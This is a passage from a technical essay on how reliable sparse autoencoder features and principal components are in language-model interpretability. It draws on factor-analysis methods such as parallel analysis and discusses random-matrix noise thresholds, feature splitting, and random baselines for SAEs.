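An overlap of 0.398 means two ordinary SAEs agree on about 23 of the 40 active features for a typical token. Allowing negative strengths raises this to about 31. Adding the isometry penalty then lowers it to about 28, so most of the improvement on this language model comes from allowing negative strengths, which is the simplest change. On activations from the image model DINOv2, negative strengths made almost no difference, but the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

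No version beat the ordinary TopK SAE on both overlap and reconstruction error for either model. The five-step encoder had the lowest error but less overlap than TopK. On Pythia, though, its codes were closer together by distance than TopK's. Distance gives more weight to strong features, so the codes probably disagreed mainly on weak ones.

The penalty did bring the dictionary entries closer to perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues' measure of how far sets of 80 entries are from perpendicular fell from 0.183 to 0.114 on Pythia. Random directions would score about 0.103, so there was little room left for improvement. If crowded dictionary entries were the main reason codes disagree, this should have made the codes more consistent. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement comes mostly from optimisation.

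The results on artificial data were far better. With 4,096 random concepts, overlap rose from 0.113 for TopK to 0.997 for the iSAE with a five-step encoder. But half of the true strengths in these data were negative, so an ordinary TopK SAE would have needed two entries for each concept, or 8,192 in total, and it had only 4,096. The penalty added nothing here, since overlap was 0.487 with and without it. The five-step encoder accounted for the rest of the gain.

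Greater consistency also made little difference in practical tests. Probes that use a few features to detect a known concept had an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four versions.

These experiments don't isolate uncertainty in the codes, because the dictionaries differed too. A feature in one SAE with no real counterpart in the other counts as a disagreement about the code, even if each dictionary has only one good code. A cleaner test would freeze one dictionary, train several encoders for it from different starting weights, and compare their codes.

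### Reading a code

An SAE's encoder returns the same code every time it processes the same activation, so rerunning it won't reveal any ambiguity. In the puppy example, an encoder that always selects "dog" and "puppy" would leave "young" inactive. A researcher who used the "young" feature to find texts about young animals would miss this text. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept, especially if the dictionary has other entries close to that feature.

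The ambiguity also affects what features mean. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, and which texts those are depends on the encoder as well as the dictionary. Psychologists had the same difficulty with factors. Peeters notes that the loadings don't determine a factor's meaning, since very different sets of scores can go with the same loadings.

Before relying on an active feature, a researcher can look for the best code that doesn't use it. A sharp rise in reconstruction error means the feature is hard to replace, but if the error barely changes, the feature may be an artifact of the encoder. Finding the best sparse code is hard, so a failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists. Nelson and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard approximate method that adds one feature at a time. On real activations, the codes it found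 were usually less consistent between SAEs than the encoders' own.

Interpretability researchers can also intervene on the network, which psychologists can't do with a pupil's abilities. But feeding the rebuilt activation back into the model doesn't help them choose between the two codes, because both produce the same activation. Removing a single feature does have different effects, since removing "young" from the first code leaves an activation of 2 × dog, while removing "puppy" from the second leaves 1 × dog. Such an experiment shows how the model responds to a change of that size in that direction, but it doesn't establish that the model had built the activation from the features in that code.

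## How many components or features are real?

PCA returns a full list of components even when the data are pure noise, and an SAE fills a dictionary of whatever size the researcher chooses. Psychologists faced this problem early because they had to decide how many abilities lie behind a set of tests before they could rotate the factors or estimate anyone's scores. The best method they found compares the data with random data of the same size.

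### Kaiser's rule and the scree plot

In 1960 Henry Kaiser proposed standardising every variable to variance 1 and keeping the components whose eigenvalues exceed 1, since a component with a smaller eigenvalue accounts for less variance than a single variable. Jha (2026) notes in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* that this rule ignores sampling error. Suppose we measure 50 unrelated variables on 200 people. The true eigenvalues are all 1, but the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.25 to 2.25. About 22 of them exceed 1, so an analyst who follows Kaiser's rule would keep them all even though the variables share no factors.

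Raymond Cattell's 1966 scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The analyst looks for an elbow where the steep drop levels off and keeps the components before it. Dobriban and Owen (2019) call this search subjective in *Deterministic parallel analysis*. Two analysts can see different elbows in the same plot, and eigenvalues that decline gradually have no elbow.

### Parallel analysis

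John Horn published a better method in 1965, called parallel analysis:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the data's correlation matrix.
2. Simulate many datasets with the same number of rows and columns, in which the variables are unrelated.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of each simulated dataset, and collect the largest from each, the second largest from each, and so on.
4. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds the average of the simulated largest ones. Test the second component against the simulated second largest, and continue until a component fails.

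Later users mostly replaced the average with the 95th percentile. In the example with 50 variables, the threshold for the first component is about 2.25 instead of 1, so the analyst would usually keep no components.

In 1992 Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu replaced the simulation with shuffling the values in each column separately, which preserves each variable's distribution but breaks its relation to the others. Analysts often make 19 shuffled datasets and keep a component only if it has more variance than the matching component in every one of them, since a component of pure noise has a one in 20 chance of passing that test.

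Parallel analysis did well in simulations long before anyone could explain why. Dobriban and Owen cite a 1986 comparison of five methods in which it was consistently accurate, and about 65% of its errors were overestimates of the number of factors. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2019) proves that it keeps factors clearly above the noise and leaves out those clearly below it. The proof assumes that there are many variables relative to the number of examples and that each factor affects many variables. Shuffling then breaks the correlations a factor creates between variables, which leaves something close to noise, while the distribution of the actual noise stays the same.

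A known fault of shuffling is that a strong factor can hide weaker ones. Suppose 400 pupils take 100 tests, each with noise of variance 1, and a general ability adds another 1 to the variance of every test. Shuffling preserves each test's variance, so the shuffled data look like noise of variance 2, and the eigenvalue threshold rises from about 2.25 to about 4.5. A second ability that adds a variance of 2 along its own direction would have a sample eigenvalue of about 3.4, so the analyst would miss it, though it would easily pass the lower threshold if the general ability were absent.

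Dobriban and Owen reduce this problem by estimating the first factor and subtracting it before they test the second. They also compute the threshold from theory instead of shuffling. Jha shows that these versions can still fail when strong and weak factors are mixed or when the noise is heavy-tailed. Both conditions seem likely in a residual stream, where a few coordinates have much larger values than the rest. Jha proposes replacing each value with its rank within its column before shuffling.

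Parallel analysis is most useful when data are scarce. As the number of examples grows, the simulated eigenvalues all approach 1 and the method turns into Kaiser's rule. A language model can supply millions of activations, and nobody expects their coordinates to be unrelated. So parallel analysis can show whether a few hundred activations contain a component that noise wouldn't produce, but it doesn't count a model's concepts.

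### What noise does to principal components

Random-matrix theory gives the threshold directly. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction and both d and n are large, the largest sample eigenvalue is close to

(1 + √(d/n))²,

the upper end of a distribution that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur derived in 1967. With 1,024 activations in 4,096 dimensions, d/n is 4 and the largest eigenvalue is about 9, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. Part of the reason is that 1,024 points span at most 1,023 dimensions after centring. The total variance of about 4,096 has to fit into those, which makes about 4 per dimension, and PCA then picks the direction with the most.

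Now suppose that one direction has a true variance of 1 + L. Jinho Baik, Debashis Paul and others worked out in the 2000s what PCA does with it. If L is at most √(d/n), the largest eigenvalue stays where noise alone would put it, and the first component has a cosine of about zero with the true direction. For larger L, the eigenvalue is about (1 + L)(1 + d/(nL)), and the squared cosine is

(1 − d/(nL²)) / (1 + d/(nL)).

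For d/n = 4 this gives:

| Excess variance L | Largest sample eigenvalue | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | – |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 13.5 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 25.2 | 0.91 |

At L = 2, the true component has three times the variance of any other direction, and PCA still misses it. At L = 4, the eigenvalue is only slightly above the noise, and PCA's estimate is 52 degrees from the true component. Halving the threshold takes four times as many examples.

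For a concept that divides the activations into two classes, the p(1 − p) rule from the first section gives L = p(1 − p)‖δ‖². With equal classes and the same 1,024 activations, PCA can detect the concept only if the class means are more than 2.83 standard deviations apart. If they are 2.5 apart, PCA can't detect the concept, but a difference of means computed from labels would have a cosine of 0.53 with the true direction. If only 1% of the activations contain the concept, the means have to be more than 14 standard deviations apart for PCA to detect it.

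### Waves from smooth data

Components can stand far above this kind of noise and still mislead if each example resembles its neighbours in time or space. From the 1970s on, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped the principal components of human genetic variation and interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008 John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that similar gradients and waves appear in simulated populations that exchange genes only with their neighbours.

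Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worked out the case of a random walk in 2018. Take T successive points of a walk in a space with so many dimensions that all its steps are nearly perpendicular. PCA depends on the table of dot products between the centred positions. The pseudo-inverse of this table is, apart from scale, a matrix that compares each point with the two beside it, and its eigenvectors are cosine waves. At time t, the score on component k is therefore proportional to

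cos(πk(t − ½)/T),

and for a long walk the component's share of the variance is about 6/(π²k²). The first component has 61% and the second 15%. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the first two components is a parabola. A walk with no preferred direction therefore looks like a smooth curve governed by a couple of variables.

In 2023 Maxwell Shinn called such patterns phantom oscillations and showed that either smoothness or shifts in time can be enough to produce them. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't reveal them, because new data are just as smooth. Parallel analysis would count them as real, because shuffling each column destroys the smoothness. A suitable null has to preserve the smoothness, for example by simulating random walks with steps of the same size as those in the data.

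Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made this comparison for the weights of two image classifiers during training, and found that the components shared the variance much as they would in a random walk with drift. Researchers have rarely run such a test on curves in the activation space of language models. Their usual controls are shuffled labels and interventions, which test for other things.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a curve in the mean activations of six datasets that a model had learned in turn, with 72% of the variance on the first component. This result should be compared with a random walk, because the algebra above shows that six successive points of a random walk would also lie along a curve, with 64% of the variance on the first component. Their control with mixed datasets shows that the activations do reflect the order of training, but the plot is weak evidence that the model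 represents time along a single direction.

The circle of weekdays has a similar explanation. If the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, and falls with distance, the first two principal components form a circle. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues moved activations to different positions on such circles, which changed the models' answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. The changed answers are evidence that the models use the circle, which its shape alone couldn't show.

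### Feature splitting

For SAEs, the size of the dictionary takes the place of the number of factors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, stresses that this size is a setting, distinct from the unknown number of features in the model. Changing it changes the features the SAE finds. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues described an example of what they called feature splitting. One SAE had a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three features replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

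Factor analysts knew that extracting too many factors can split them. In 1996, James Wood, Douglas Tataryn and Richard Gorsuch found in simulations that extracting too many did less damage than extracting too few. The parallel with dictionary features is only partial, because the simulated data had a known number of factors, so any further division was an error. When a larger dictionary splits a base64 feature into letters and digits, it may be describing base64 in more detail, since letters and digits really are different.

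Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of features at some size. They define a canonical set as unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). They used eight SAEs of GPT-2 activations, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two of Gemma 2 2B activations, with 16,384 and 32,768.

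To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a feature lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had this information, and the reconstruction now counts it twice. In GPT-2, features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to lower the error. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest features in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

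Some of this novelty may come from the SAEs' random starting weights rather than their size. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs of the same size learn different features if they start from different random weights. Stitching between SAEs of equal size would show how much of the novelty comes from the starting weights.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and reconstructed each of the first SAE's 49,152 entries from about four of its own. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

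The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the dictionary entries. There was no comparison with random directions, but we estimate that four entries from a random dictionary of that size would explain only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Training would raise this somewhat, but probably not close to 55%, so the dictionary entries do share parts. The remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein that isn't a combination of the other concepts.

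Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features needs two to describe a blue square, one for blue and one for square. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so it can describe the blue square with a single feature, which lowers the penalty. They conclude that no single size gives a canonical set of features, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

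### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) dispute this conclusion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact combination of at most K features from a dictionary of M, and that small sets of dictionary entries are far enough from linear dependence. They prove that no other dictionary of this kind can describe the same activations with fewer than K features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K features on some input.

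The theorem requires that all combinations of K features occur, with strengths that vary freely. The colours and shapes don't meet this condition, because no shape is both red and blue, so the nine-feature dictionary doesn't contradict the theorem by using one feature at a time instead of two. The example also fails the condition if blue and square always have the same strengths, because a single direction can then represent both. If their strengths varied independently, no single "blue square" direction could fit every case. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how freely a model's concepts vary, which is an empirical question.

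A second theorem applies when the dictionary is too small. If the sparsity is right and training comes close enough to the best possible error, the SAE recovers the most common atomic features, and a larger SAE also recovers less common ones. A broad feature that splits into more specific ones should therefore reappear alongside them in a still larger SAE.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches at all five larger sizes. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal components, most pairs shared none and no pair shared more than 15%. For three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, SAEs of the two largest sizes recovered every level best. In some cases a parent feature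 did get worse and then return.

These results weaken the argument that features are arbitrary because they split. But 30% of the features at size 4,096 did not persist, and vectors for whole texts may behave differently from activations at single tokens. The results also don't establish how many features there are. Peng and colleagues describe M as unknown and probably very large.

### Interpretable features in random networks

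A feature can persist across sizes because it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. They kept the trained word vectors in some of the random versions and randomised them in others. As a control, they also ran the trained models with fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word had a different vector each time.

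They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature using texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. The scores were similar for trained and random networks, and much lower for the control. Individual features from the control had AUROCs close to 0.5, while many features from trained networks scored above 0.9. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

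The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, as with the probes on random networks described earlier. An SAE can then learn a feature for the word "trainers" or "small", which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random networks differed in the entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens, which is low if the feature responds to a single token. Entropy stayed low at every layer in random networks. In trained networks it rose with depth, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, because the control, whose features had no discernible meaning, also scored high.

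Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average description score doesn't show that SAEs have learned something from trained networks. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them. Gerasimov and colleagues' control with a randomised GPT-2 supports this distinction, since retraining the SAEs revealed a difference that did not appear in the description scores.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, and trained the dictionary. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B.

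| Measure | Fully trained | Random dictionary | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score for editing facts about a place or person | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Random features did as well as trained ones for probing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some are bound to correlate with any given concept. But full training clearly helped with reconstruction and editing.

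Korznikov and colleagues' headline result, that random baselines match trained SAEs, relies mainly on a third version, whose dictionary entries start at random and can move as long as their cosine with the starting point stays at 0.8 or more. It explained 0.79 of the variance, its feature descriptions were 88% accurate compared with 90% for full training, and it matched or beat full training at editing. This baseline is much less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows an entry to turn by up to 37 degrees. An entry that starts perpendicular to a concept can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

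They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When features differed widely in frequency, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining 71% of the variance. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively common features, which helps explain the difference, since the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences at the frequencies used. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

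When all 3,200 features were equally common, one SAE design recovered only 3 of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The first design's failure is harder to excuse because the right dictionary could be found, but training did not reach it. This also matters for the theory of atomic features, whose guarantee applies only if training gets close to the best possible error.

The benchmarks add to the uncertainty. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and found that two of its measures were too unreliable to use and that others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

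### A parallel analysis for dictionaries

Researchers have begun to use null tests for SAEs, but these mostly answer narrower questions than how large a dictionary should be. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested whether 512 of the most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M were related to the sentiment of film reviews. The knockoff method gives each feature a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no relationship of its own with the sentiment label. A regression is then fitted to both the features and their copies, and a feature is selected if its weight exceeds its copy's by a large enough margin. The number of copies that get larger weights than their originals indicates how many false positives to expect.

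At a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't show that. A real feature for HTML tags would also fail, because it has nothing to do with sentiment. The 10% guarantee is only approximate, because the copies were Gaussian and SAE features are usually zero.

*Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (2025) gives a chance level for the strongest correlation between a feature and any of c known categories, about √(2 log(2c)/(n − 1)) for n images. The formula requires natural logarithms, which give 0.06 for 46 categories and 2,378 images. The paper's figure of 0.041 corresponds to base-10 logarithms. A correlation above the chance level is unlikely to result just from searching many categories, but the formula can't show that the categories are the right ones.

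A counterpart of parallel analysis would need random data to which the same SAE could be fitted. What counts as random depends on the structure in question:

| Null | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each coordinate separately | The distribution of each coordinate | All relations between coordinates |
| Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance | All variances and correlations | Sparse, heavy-tailed structure |
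| Randomise the network's weights | The text and the architecture | Everything the network learned |
| Fix the SAE's dictionary at random | The real activations | Learned directions |

Shuffling is a poor choice here, because an SAE would do better on the real activations than on shuffled ones just by learning the covariance, for which PCA is enough. The Gaussian null is closer to what we need, because it lacks the sparse structure that lets an SAE fix its axes when factor analysis can't. A researcher could train SAEs of increasing size on real and Gaussian activations, and stop when doubling the dictionary improves reconstruction of new data no more for the real activations than for the Gaussian ones. Heap and colleagues made a related comparison at a fixed dictionary size, but didn't use it to choose the size. SAEs needed much less activity to reach a given accuracy on artificial data built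 from sparse features than on Gaussian data with the same mean and variance. The gap was smaller for GloVe word vectors.

A dictionary that passes the Gaussian test may still describe only the text, so the researcher would need to repeat the comparison with a randomised network. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) reports null tests for every combination of model and dictionary size, which at least makes such checks routine.

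Even a good null model might not give a fixed number of features. The factor model assumes a few factors plus noise, so there is a point at which to stop counting. Concepts in text probably keep getting rarer with no clear cutoff, and a concept contributes less to the variance as it gets rarer. More text would then bring more concepts above the noise, so the number of features found would depend on the amount of data.
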